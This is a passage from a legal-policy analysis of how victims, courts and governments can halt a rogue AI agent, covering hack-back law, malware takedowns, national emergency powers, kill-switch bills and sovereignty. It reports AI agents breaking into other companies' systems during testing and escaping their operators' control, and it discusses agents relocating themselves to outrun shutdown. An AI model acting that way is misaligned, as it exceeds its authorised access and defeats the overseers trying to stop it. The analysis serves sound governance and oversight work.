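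Private necessity fits the water utility's situation best because it doesn't depend on the other party having done anything wrong. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock, and the owner's servant cast it loose. Vermont's highest court held that the family had a right to be there. Two years later, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. Minnesota's highest court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage.

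An engineer could argue by analogy with tort cases that a firm may interfere with a stranger's server to prevent much greater harm, provided that it pays for what it breaks. The analogy is reasonable, but tort law does not settle whether the engineer has committed a crime. The US Supreme Court said in 2001, in a case about medical cannabis, that it was an open question whether federal courts may recognise a necessity defence that a criminal statute doesn't provide. Under English law, the nearest defence, duress of circumstances, requires a threat of death or serious injury, so lost revenue or stolen data would not be enough.

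No reported American or British decision appears to have accepted defence of property or private necessity as an answer to a charge of computer intrusion. The closest case is *United States v. Heckenkamp* (2007). A system administrator at the University of Wisconsin discovered that a student's computer had been used to break into the university's mail server. He logged into that computer remotely, using a password he had found earlier, to confirm it was the right machine. The Ninth Circuit held that the search did not violate the student's constitutional rights, given the urgent need to protect the server.

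That decision helps a victim less than it might seem. The student was challenging the evidence against him, and nobody had charged the administrator. The student's computer was also connected to the university's network, under a policy that allowed staff to act in emergencies. The administrator only looked around the computer before having it disconnected.

### Should governments license private hack-back?

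Legislatures could create an exception if the courts won't. Representative Tom Graves proposed one in the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version got out of committee. The bill would have given the victim of a persistent intrusion a defence to criminal charges under the CFAA for entering the attacker's computer to gather evidence, watch the attacker or disrupt the attack. The victim would first have had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for its acknowledgement.

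The defence Graves proposed did not cover destroying other people's data, so a victim could perhaps have halted an agent but not deleted it. It also excluded intrusion into an "intermediary" computer, one that the attacker uses but doesn't own. The machine that relayed the attack on Hugging Face belonged to a Modal customer, so the defence would not have covered breaking into it. The agent's operator could still have sued, and foreign prosecutors could have ignored the Act.

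The Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, a 2025 bill from Representative David Schweikert, would let the president commission private parties to seize the people and property of cybercriminal enterprises abroad. It would revive letters of marque, the licenses governments once gave private shipowners to capture enemy vessels. The US Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant them. The bill is poorly suited to stopping a rogue agent, because an AI company that loses control of a test is not a criminal enterprise and getting a presidential commission is slow.

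*Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a memorandum President Trump signed on 12 August 2026, orders the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to set up a programme in which vetted American companies break into, and if necessary disrupt, the systems of foreign criminal groups. The companies work under contract and may have to post a bond of at least $1 million. Directors from the two departments must review each operation and approve it in writing beforehand, and they may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

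The programme relies on the CFAA's exception for lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) observe in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that no court has squarely decided whether that exception protects a private company working for the government. The memorandum doesn't address state hacking statutes, foreign law or lawsuits by third parties. Cooper and Chertoff conclude that the arrangement is closer to defence contracting than to a general right to hack back, and that established contractors are more likely to take part than victims are.

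The programme would do little for most victims of a rogue agent. Its targets must be foreign groups that conduct cyber-enabled crime, and a company that lost control of a test would hardly count as one. A participating company that finds it has unintentionally targeted an American person or a computer in the United States must stop and report it. Hugging Face could not have used the programme against OpenAI. A victim can pass information to a participating company, which can then propose an operation, but the victim gains no right to carry one out.

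Supporters of private action make a serious argument that firms have the capacity to respond to attacks. The White House memorandum cites the private sector's scale and speed, and the July intrusion offers some support, since Hugging Face ended it with no visible help from the police. A specialist firm may know more about an attack than any official, and know it hours earlier. A licence could also require training, insurance and record-keeping for work that some firms might otherwise do secretly.

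The main argument against letting victims strike back is that they often don't know whom they are hitting, as Hugging Face would not have known in July. A wrong guess harms a bystander, and may cause a dispute between governments if the bystander is abroad. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that a panel of experts at Harvard all agreed that companies should not be responsible for retaliating against hackers. Retaliation isn't quite the same as stopping an attack in progress, but both require identifying the right machine.

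Deterrence, one of the usual arguments for hack-back, is weaker against rogue agents. The prospect of a counterattack might discourage a criminal gang. It might also encourage an operator to test its agents more carefully, but it cannot discourage the operator from an intrusion it never decided to make. The remaining argument is that hack-back can stop the harm quickly, which supports a narrow emergency power to suspend a process, with compensation for mistakes. Neither Graves's bill nor the August programme provides quite that.

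Licensed companies may also send their own agents. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum doesn't rule this out, and recommends testing such agents on simulated networks, monitoring them in real time and building in a way to shut them down. Cooper and Chertoff warn that if one of these agents got past its limits, it would by definition be operating outside government supervision, which could expose its company to heavy liability.

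### The water utility's options

Suppose the water supply about to fail is in the United States (State C) and the server is in the United Kingdom (State B). The utility may disconnect its controls from the internet, cancel every password the agent has used and run the plant by hand if its staff can do it safely. It should also ask every supplier it can identify to help stop the agent. The hosting company wants a court order, but the model provider may not require one, and its contract probably allows it to cut off the operator at once.

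If these steps fail, the utility's engineer might consider entering the British server. That would satisfy the elements of the CFAA offences and, because the server is in Britain, the Computer Misuse Act offences. The 2015 Act wouldn't authorise it because neither the operator nor the hosting company has consented. The August programme wouldn't help either, because the operator is an unresponsive firm and, as far as anyone knows, not a criminal group.

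The engineer's best argument would be necessity, which would be stronger here than in almost any ordinary hacking case because losing water could endanger hospital patients and there is very little time. A British court would still ask whether the engineer reasonably feared death or serious injury, and whether manual operation or emergency water supplies could have prevented that harm. It might also ask whether halting the agent was likely to keep the water running. In an American tort claim, the utility could rely on *Vincent* but would expect to pay for any damage.

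In either country, suspending the one process would be easier to defend than deleting it.

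## When can courts and governments have an agent shut down on their own territory?

A victim that is not allowed to break into the operator's server can ask a judge to have the agent stopped. Since 2010, American judges have repeatedly let the FBI and private companies disable malicious software on machines whose owners often didn't know it was there. Other countries have given ministers or police officers their own powers to intervene. Nearly all of this law is aimed at criminals or foreign spies, so it is an imperfect fit for an agent with a lawful operator.

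### How a court-authorised takedown works

A takedown starts with an application, usually made in secret so that the hackers cannot prepare. An investigator swears a statement that describes the malware, explains how to recognise the infected machines, and sets out what the government wants to send them. The judge then needs a legal basis for saying yes, and American judges have mainly used three:

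- **A search warrant under Rule 41** of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since December 2016, one magistrate judge has been able to authorise remote access to hacked computers across the country, if they are in at least five federal court districts.
- **A civil injunction.** Federal statutes let the government ask a court to stop a continuing fraud or illegal interception of communications.
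- **Seizure of domain names.** Much malware fetches its instructions from a web address. If the government takes over the address, the infected machines contact a government server instead.

In April 2011, the Justice Department combined an injunction with seizures against Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords and had infected more than two million computers. The department sued 13 unnamed defendants in Connecticut, seized five control servers and 29 domain names, and obtained a temporary restraining order that let it run a substitute server. When an infected machine requested instructions, the substitute server sent a command to stop Coreflood. The program restarted at every reboot, so the server had to keep sending the command. Requests from infected American machines fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000 in a little over a week, according to the government's court filings.

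But the program was still on those machines, and the government deleted it only where the owner agreed in writing. By June the FBI had removed it from about 19,000 computers belonging to 24 victims. Internet providers helped notify the other victims, who could opt out of the court's order if they wanted to keep Coreflood.

Ten years later, the FBI deleted hackers' files from servers before telling the owners. The hackers had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small files that let them return and issue commands. Many owners had removed the files, but hundreds of American servers still had them. On 9 April 2021 a judge in Texas issued a 14-day warrant. The FBI used the hackers' passwords to reach each web shell, kept a copy as evidence, and sent the server a command to delete only that file. It didn't repair the underlying flaw or look for other malware. The court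 allowed the FBI to delay notice because a warning might have led the hackers to change the files. The FBI then emailed the owners it could identify and asked internet providers to pass the message to the rest.

The FBI needed France's help to remove PlugX, spying software that the Justice Department attributes to hackers backed by China. The French security firm Sekoia had found the server that controlled the software, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, Courthouse News reports. This let investigators use PlugX's self-destruct function, which made the software delete the files it had created, stop running and delete itself. The FBI first tested the commands to make sure they didn't affect legitimate functions. According to the Justice Department, it obtained nine warrants in Pennsylvania between August 2024 and January 2025 and removed PlugX from about 4,258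 American computers and networks. It again gave notice through internet providers.

The American warrants covered only machines in the United States. For machines elsewhere, Sekoia used a legal framework covering ten countries to send 59,475 clean-up commands to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

### What carries over to an AI agent

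A remote-access warrant suits machines that an agent has broken into, such as the relay on Modal's platform from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The relay's owner was a victim and would presumably have wanted the agents removed. Nobody has hacked the operator's own server, so American investigators would normally need an ordinary warrant for it from a judge in the district where it is located, on the ground that somebody is using it to commit a crime.

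A warrant to shut down an agent requires a suspected crime, and an agent's break-in may not be a crime if its operator never intended it. This matters least at the start, because investigators who find an unexplained intrusion have good reason to suspect a criminal, as Hugging Face did when it went to the police. The case for a warrant weakens once the operator explains that a test went wrong, but by then the operator should itself be stopping the agent.

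Nobody defended the Coreflood botnet in court, because its makers would have had to identify themselves, but the operator of an AI agent may well contest a shutdown. It could argue that the agent also runs its customer service and that the logs have been misread, and it could request its property back as an aggrieved owner under Rule 41. A judge who expects such a challenge has good reason to order suspension rather than deletion and to hear the operator within days.

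The FBI's method would be harder to apply to AI agents than its legal theory. The FBI could test one command and send it thousands of times because every copy of PlugX responded in the same way. AI agents have no common self-destruct function, and the experiments described earlier show that telling a model to stop is unreliable. An order would therefore have to go to a person or firm that controls the program, the server or the model. The closest equivalent to seizing a control server is closing the account through which an agent calls its model. This cuts off every copy that depends on the account, wherever it is running, but doesn't stop an agent whose operator has downloaded the model.

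PlugX also stayed where it was during the months the FBI spent finding it, but an AI agent might move. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concede in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that cutting the power is unlikely to work on a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. A takedown can still succeed when the other side resists. When the FBI disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 devices in 2024, the hackers tried and failed to stop it, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

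### How Microsoft obtains these orders as a private company

A firm can go to court itself without waiting for prosecutors. In February 2010 Microsoft went to a federal court in Virginia about a botnet called Waledac, and the court ordered the company that runs the .com registry to cut off 277 domain names. Microsoft has brought many such cases since, and the procedure has become fairly standard.

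Microsoft sues "John Does", because it doesn't know who the hackers are, and asks for a temporary restraining order without telling them. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, it must give sworn facts showing that it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can be heard, and its lawyer must explain why the defendants shouldn't be notified first. It normally has to post security to cover the defendants' losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the court can extend it once for the same length, or for longer if the defendants agree. Microsoft must try to notify the defendants, often by email and on a public website, before the court decides on a longer injunction, but they rarely appear.

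The part of the order that achieves the shutdown is usually addressed to a third party, such as a registry or hosting company. An injunction binds the defendants and those who knowingly act together with them, which doesn't obviously include an innocent third party. Microsoft therefore also invokes the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts direct third parties to help carry out their orders. The hosting company's own staff then disconnect the server, so no one has to hack into it.

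Courts have also found a way to deal with targets that keep switching domains. In Microsoft's case against a Russian hacking group it called Strontium, the judge appointed a special master, a private lawyer or retired judge who can approve action against new domains without another lawsuit. By August 2018 Microsoft had used this approach 12 times to shut down 84 websites. A similar arrangement could work against an agent that keeps opening new accounts, if someone can find the accounts as fast as the agent opens them.

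Microsoft has already used this route in a case involving AI. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people, alleging that they had used customers' stolen keys to get around the safeguards on its AI image service, and the court let it seize a website they relied on. But those defendants were people abusing a model on a service Microsoft owned.

A water utility would have a weaker case than Microsoft in some respects. Microsoft often argues that hackers misuse its trademarks, a claim most victims can't make. A utility could sue under the CFAA, where a threat to public health or safety can substitute for the usual $5,000 loss, or bring negligence and nuisance claims, which don't require proof of intent. But its evidence of irreparable harm would be much stronger than Microsoft's.

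### Emergency powers in Australia, Japan, the EU and the UK

Ministers and regulators can sometimes act without going to court first. The table lists the main powers in four jurisdictions, though none of these powers mentions rogue agents.

| Power | Who decides | Threshold | Review | Territorial limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, Part 3A | The home affairs minister; direct intervention also needs the agreement of the prime minister and defence minister | A cyber incident that seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security, where the infrastructure's owner is unwilling or unable to resolve it | Courts can review legality, but the main judicial review statute does not apply | Critical infrastructure in Australia |
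| Japan: 2025 amendments to the police powers act | Specially designated police officers | Urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, body or property | An independent commission approves beforehand, or receives notice afterwards if there is no time | Can extend to servers abroad, after consultation with the foreign minister |
| European Union: AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | The EU courts | General-purpose AI models on the EU market |
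| United Kingdom: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | An emergency threatening serious damage in the UK, an urgent need, and inadequate existing law | Regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them; courts can quash them | Emergencies that threaten the UK |

In Australia, the state can act on a victim's computers. The minister can first order a company to hand over information or take specified steps. If that would not work, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, can enter the affected systems and alter or delete data. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, and the minister must consult the company unless the delay would defeat the purpose. Water systems qualify if they serve at least 100,000 connections, which a utility supplying 400,000 people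 might well do. An intrusion that mainly involves reading files, as the one at the Medicare statistics portal apparently did, would probably not be serious enough to justify using the power.

The Act also rules out offensive cyber action against whoever is responsible for the incident. If Australia were State C in the worked case, its agency could help remove the agent from the utility but could not use this power to pursue it into State B.

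Japan's law goes further. Legislation that parliament passed in May 2025 allows police officers to tell a server's administrator to remove an attacking program, or to remove it themselves. The prime minister can give a similar task to the armed forces when a highly organised foreign attack threatens especially important systems. The legislation set these powers to take effect within 18 months. Japan's law is the best fit of the four because the police threshold depends mainly on the danger, so officers would have less need to settle what an agent's operator intended. But when the server is abroad, consulting Japan's foreign minister doesn't secure the other country's consent.

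The European Commission's power concerns AI models rather than individual agents. The Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. It may begin with a "structured dialogue", which would be too slow with only six hours left. Recalling a model because one customer has lost control of an agent would also cut off every other customer. National authorities can act against a particular AI system that presents a risk, but under the Act the operator may get up to 15 working days to correct it. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that the EU built its rules for human operators and static software, and they are right about emergency shutdown.

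Britain has no power aimed specifically at AI. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government rejected calls for a kill switch. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give directions to regulated firms, including large data centres, when a compromise of those firms' systems threatens national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader and expressly covers disruption of water supplies, but the harm must threaten the United Kingdom or part of it. A minister could therefore use it for a failing reservoir in Kent, but not for one in Ohio just because the agent was running in London.

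### What American law provides

The United States has no general statutory power to order a rogue agent stopped, and Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't create one. President Trump's order of 2 June sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

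Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that they believed would help hackers, but Anthropic considered the problem minor. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026). It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the result a global kill switch, although the department had not ordered a worldwide shutdown. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

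The government did not publish its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. Under export rules, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without consulting the public. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap too, since in January it passed a bill extending export controls to remote access. War on the Rocks reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded every possible source of authority. Such a challenge is difficult because the 2018 Act exempts the department from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies.

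The episode is good evidence that an official can get a model switched off in an evening if the company running it complies. It is much weaker evidence that the official would be acting lawfully, especially against an American operator whose agent was attacking an American victim, since such a case may not involve an export.

Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could both quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. Cutting the power also might not stop the system, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court.

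One proposal in Congress to fill the gap is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. The triggers include at least 10 deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or a model's attempt to evade shutdown, according to Lieu's office. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, but the bill covers only developers earning at least $500 million a year from a qualifying model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The firm in the worked case only runs an agent and might be too small to be covered. A trigger based on deaths may also come too late to help a utility whose water is still flowing.

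In November, three other members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that this phrase sets a standard of judgement without specifying what evidence would meet it. That is a fair criticism, but an agent could do something terrible that a precise list left out.

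State law imposes reporting duties and allows lawsuits. California's 2025 statute on advanced AI requires large developers to report an incident to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it doesn't let the state halt anything. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give California the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

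California's attorney general is meanwhile using older law to seek a court order changing OpenAI's practices. In a suit filed on 16 November, he argues that the company's unsafe development of its models is a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

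If California wins its suit, a court could supervise how OpenAI tests its agents. But the state sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) criticize courts for answering questions about agents slowly and after the fact. That criticism fits the California suit well, but it applies less to emergency injunctions, which judges can grant in hours.

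### The water utility: what a judge could order in six hours

Suppose again that the utility is in the United States (State C) and the server is in the United Kingdom (State B). The hosting company will act on a court order, so the utility needs one from an English judge. A High Court duty judge is available at all hours for urgent cases and can hear an application by telephone and without notice to the operator.

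The utility could sue the operator in America and ask the English court for a temporary order in support, which the Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982 allows. The court could make an order against the hosting company even though the company has done nothing wrong. English courts have required innocent internet providers to block websites selling counterfeit Cartier goods, and in 2018 the Supreme Court held that the trademark owners should pay the providers' costs of blocking them.

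The judge would ask whether the utility has a serious case, whether money could make up for the harm, and which side would suffer more if the decision turned out to be wrong. The last question strongly favors the utility, because losing a water supply is far worse than having a process suspended. The utility would have to disclose the weaknesses in its evidence, including any doubt that halting the agent would keep the water running, and would normally promise to compensate anyone the order wrongly harms.

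A sensible order would name the server and the customer account, require the hosting company to suspend them, preserve their contents and not restart them, and set a hearing within a few days at which the operator could object. If the agent had copies elsewhere, the order could cover the customer's other accounts at the same company, but not machines belonging to a host unknown to the judge.

Six hours is tight but possible. The judge may need only an hour. The greater risk is that the utility spends the first four or five hours finding the server, identifying the company behind it and hiring a London lawyer.

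An American judge could act just as fast but could not send anyone to the server. Rule 41 gives American magistrates no general power to authorise searches in other countries, and an FBI agent who accessed the server remotely from Ohio would raise the questions of international law discussed next. The utility also could not have an American injunction enforced in London, because English courts generally enforce American judgments only if they are final and for a fixed sum of money. Under the Convention on Cybercrime, Britain and the United States run 24-hour police contact points, which can help to preserve evidence and locate suspects but have no power to halt a program.

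The American court's reach depends more on which companies it has authority over than on where the machines are. If the British hosting company is a subsidiary of an American cloud provider, a judge in Ohio may be able to order the parent to suspend the account from the United States, though the judge would have to consider whether that intruded on British authority. If the agent calls a model run by an American company, the judge could order that company to cut off the agent's access, which would leave the program on the British server with no model to direct it.

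## When does disabling an agent on a foreign server breach international law?

Suppose an FBI officer in Ohio logs into a British server and halts an AI agent running on it. If this breaches no obligation the United States owes to Britain, the United States needs no excuse and doesn't have to prove that anyone else broke the law first. If it does breach one, the act is wrongful unless one of the six circumstances precluding wrongfulness applies, and most of these have strict conditions.

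No general treaty covers governments' remote entry into foreign computers, so the question falls mostly under customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as binding. These rules clearly forbid sending police officers across a border to unplug a server, but states disagree about whether they also forbid disabling an agent remotely.

### Is sovereignty a rule or only a principle?

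Sovereignty includes a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. The British government accepts that sovereignty is fundamental but denies that a remote operation can breach it. As attorney general, Wright (2018) said in the speech *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* that he could find no "specific rule or additional prohibition for cyber activity" beyond the ban on coercive intervention. Braverman (2022), a later attorney general, repeated this view in *International Law in Future Frontiers* and added that any prohibition must be clearly established in international law. On the British view, a state may enter a foreign server as long as it neither coerces the other state nor uses force.

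Corn and Taylor, two American military lawyers writing in a personal capacity, made the fullest argument for this position in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017). They point out that states have long sent spies into each other's territory and that international law does not generally prohibit espionage. They also note that the law treats each kind of space differently. An aircraft needs permission to enter foreign airspace, a ship may often pass through foreign waters without it, and a satellite may fly over any country. They conclude that there is no uniform rule of sovereignty to carry over to computers, and that states must develop one through practice if they want it.

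The argument from espionage does little to help a state that wants to disable an agent, because a spy usually copies information, while disabling an agent changes what happens on the server. The International Court of Justice has also treated territorial sovereignty as something a state can breach. *In Defense of Sovereignty in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* cites the court's 2015 finding that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's territorial sovereignty, which the court made without deciding whether Nicaragua had also used force unlawfully. Corn and Taylor answer that the court's sovereignty cases involved a substantial military presence or control of territory. That distinction is fair, but it concerns how much intrusion amounts to a breach, not whether the rule exists.

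Most states that have taken a clear position disagree with Britain and treat sovereignty as a rule. According to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), delivered at the United Nations in July, more than 100 states have published views on international law in cyberspace, individually or through a regional body. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a 2026 survey of NATO's 32 members, 17 of which have issued national positions. Most allies consider sovereignty a rule, while Britain rejects that view with some American support.

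The Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) commits all EU member states to the rule that a violation of sovereignty is wrongful even if it involves neither intervention nor force. The African Union (2024), which has 55 members, goes further and says that any unauthorised access by one state to computer infrastructure in another is unlawful.

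The American position is less definite than Britain's. In *International Law and Cyberspace*, a lecture he gave as the State Department's acting legal adviser, Visek (2024) recalled his predecessor's 2016 view that remote operations on foreign devices are not automatically unlawful, particularly if they have little or no effect. But he also recalled that an operation could sometimes violate international law without amounting to force. The United States has therefore left open the option of conducting some of these operations without fully adopting Britain's view.

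Both sides have interests at stake. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul worked on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding restatement by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, their reply to Corn and Taylor, they suggest that states hesitant to accept sovereignty as a rule value their own freedom to operate more than protection from others. The African Union fears that in practice only the most powerful states would be able to use rules permitting intrusion. Lahmann, in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, contrasts the United States and its Five Eyes intelligence partners with China, Russia and Iran. But the Five Eyes are themselves split, since Canada and New Zealand have accepted that territorial sovereignty is a rule.

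The case for treating sovereignty as a rule is stronger, because so many states now support it. A government planning to enter a foreign server should assume that doing so can breach sovereignty, and then ask how much it can do there without causing a breach.

### How much interference amounts to a breach?

The African Union treats unauthorised access to a foreign server as a breach of sovereignty in itself, expressly rejecting any minimum level of harm. *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls this approach "pure" sovereignty, as opposed to "relative" sovereignty. France comes close to this position. In 2019 its defence ministry stated that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems, or any effect a state produces on French territory by digital means, breaches sovereignty.

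Other supporters of the rule judge an operation by its effects. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, regards causing more than trivial physical damage or injury as a clear breach. He thinks the prevailing view also covers operations that cause a permanent loss of functionality, where the equipment or a system relying on it no longer works, or that force the owner to replace parts. For example, the oil company Saudi Aramco had to replace hard drives after a 2012 attack that affected 35,000 computers.

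There is much less agreement about smaller effects. Some of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that having to reinstall an operating system should count as a loss of functionality. Some would also have included data deletion with no further consequence, or a temporary but significant interruption, but the group reached no consensus. Most did not think that copying data from a foreign server was in itself a breach. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues instead that spying on a server can violate sovereignty without causing harm.

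National positions differ. Slovenia, in its 2026 position, counts even a temporary loss of functionality if the state intended to cause it. A responder who suspends an agent intends to stop it working, but one could argue that the server has lost no functionality if everything else on it still runs.

In its 2022 statement, collected by the CCDCOE, Canada accepts that a state can cause some loss of functionality in another state without that state's consent. It also allows a state to take measures with negligible effects against "malicious cyber actors". That comes close to permitting a state to suspend an agent, but an operator that has lost control of a test may not be malicious.

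The table applies four positions to three ways of disabling the agent. Its conclusions are inferences from general statements and assume that the responding state has neither consent nor any other excuse.

| Act | African Union | Slovenia | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the agent's process | Breach, because the access itself is unlawful | Possible breach, although the process can resume | Probably no breach if the effects are negligible | No breach of sovereignty |
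| Deleting the agent's files | Breach | Probable breach if the program no longer works | Depends on how serious the loss is | No breach of sovereignty |
| Wiping the whole server | Breach | Breach | Probable breach, especially if other customers lose service | No breach of sovereignty, but possibly intervention |

Deleting the files may be less serious than it sounds if the operator has a backup, and suspending the agent may be more serious if it was running something important. Wiping the server is the hardest to defend because it stops every program on the machine, including those of unrelated customers.

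A state can also breach another state's sovereignty by interfering with its inherently governmental functions, such as collecting taxes, holding elections or enforcing the law. Schmitt notes that this kind of breach requires no damage. If the server in State B also ran the tax authority's website, a short interruption that would otherwise be too minor might be a breach. The law does not settle whether an operation violates a third country's sovereignty when it affects that country's government data. Schmitt's example is an operation against a data centre in Luxembourg that prevents Estonia's government from using its own records.

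In the water utility case, legality therefore depends heavily on where the server is. If an American agency suspends one process on a server in London, Britain would struggle to claim a breach of sovereignty without abandoning its own position. If the server were in Nairobi, the agency would be acting unlawfully by the African Union's standard as soon as it gained access.

### Why police powers stop at the border

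The limits on law enforcement are stricter. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Corn and Taylor cite the same judgment for the idea that nobody should presume restrictions on a state's freedom, but the court described this rule as a restriction.

In one of Schmitt's examples, which is close to the case of a rogue agent, a police program detects criminal activity, enters the computers behind it in another country, and disables them. He considers this a breach regardless of the damage, because only the state where the computers are located may enforce the law there or allow someone else to do so. The African Union also rejects enforcement on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity from that territory, even if the enforcement does no harm.

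States have occasionally objected to intrusions much less serious than a shutdown. In 2000, FBI agents invited two Russian hackers to Seattle for a fake job interview, recorded their passwords, and used the passwords to download evidence from servers in Russia. An American court allowed the evidence, but in 2002 Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents.

A state might argue that its cyber agency was protecting a water supply, not enforcing any law. The argument is stronger if the agency only suspends the process, collects no evidence for a prosecution, and claims no authority over the operator. It is much weaker if the FBI acts on a warrant from an Ohio judge. But the distinction is uncomfortable because it would give soldiers and intelligence officers more freedom than police officers acting under a judge's supervision, and a host state that objects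 to the entry is unlikely to care which department carried it out.

Britain's position does not clearly exempt this kind of act. Britain denies that there is a cyber-specific rule on sovereignty, but that does not mean it accepts that foreign police may exercise their powers on British servers.

### When disabling an agent becomes intervention

Every state, including Britain, accepts the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice said that an act breaches this ban only if it uses coercion and concerns matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or economic policy.

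Coercion is usually defined as forcing a state to do something it would not otherwise do, or preventing it from doing something it otherwise would. Schmitt stresses that coercion targets a state's policy, not the machine that the operation hits. He imagines a state using ransomware against another country's only international port. The operation is intervention if the attacker wants to force the country to send its trade through the attacker's own ports, but not if the attacker only wants money.

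Suspending a rogue agent is therefore unlikely to be intervention. State C wants its water back and isn't trying to change State B's policies. State B can still regulate its data centres, and could even allow the operator to restart the agent.

Braverman defined coercion more broadly, to include depriving a state of control over matters it may decide freely, even if no one can identify a specific decision the state was forced to make. Her examples include disabling hospital computer systems. The African Union also takes a fairly broad view and does not require the coercion to succeed. If State C wiped a large server and shut down a hospital in State B, it might therefore be accused of intervention even by a government that recognises no separate rule on sovereignty.

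State C could still argue that it was not trying to coerce anyone. This argument would probably succeed under Slovenia's position, which requires an intention to change the target state's behaviour. The result is less certain under Braverman's definition, which depends on the overall scale and effect of an operation. If the effects were comparable to those of a conventional attack, the ban on the use of force would apply too.

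### What the United States did to TrickBot

In September 2020 the United States appears to have disrupted the TrickBot botnet across many countries without announcing any legal basis. TrickBot's malware stole passwords and helped criminals install ransomware. Its operators, Russian-speaking criminals, had infected at least a million computers.

On 22 September, infected machines received a new settings file that replaced the addresses of TrickBot's control servers with 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to refer to itself. Machines that accepted the file could no longer reach the criminals. The same thing happened on 1 October. Someone also filled TrickBot's records with millions of fake victims. On 9 October the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that US Cyber Command was responsible and wanted to protect the coming presidential election. The officials did not expect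 the disruption to be permanent.

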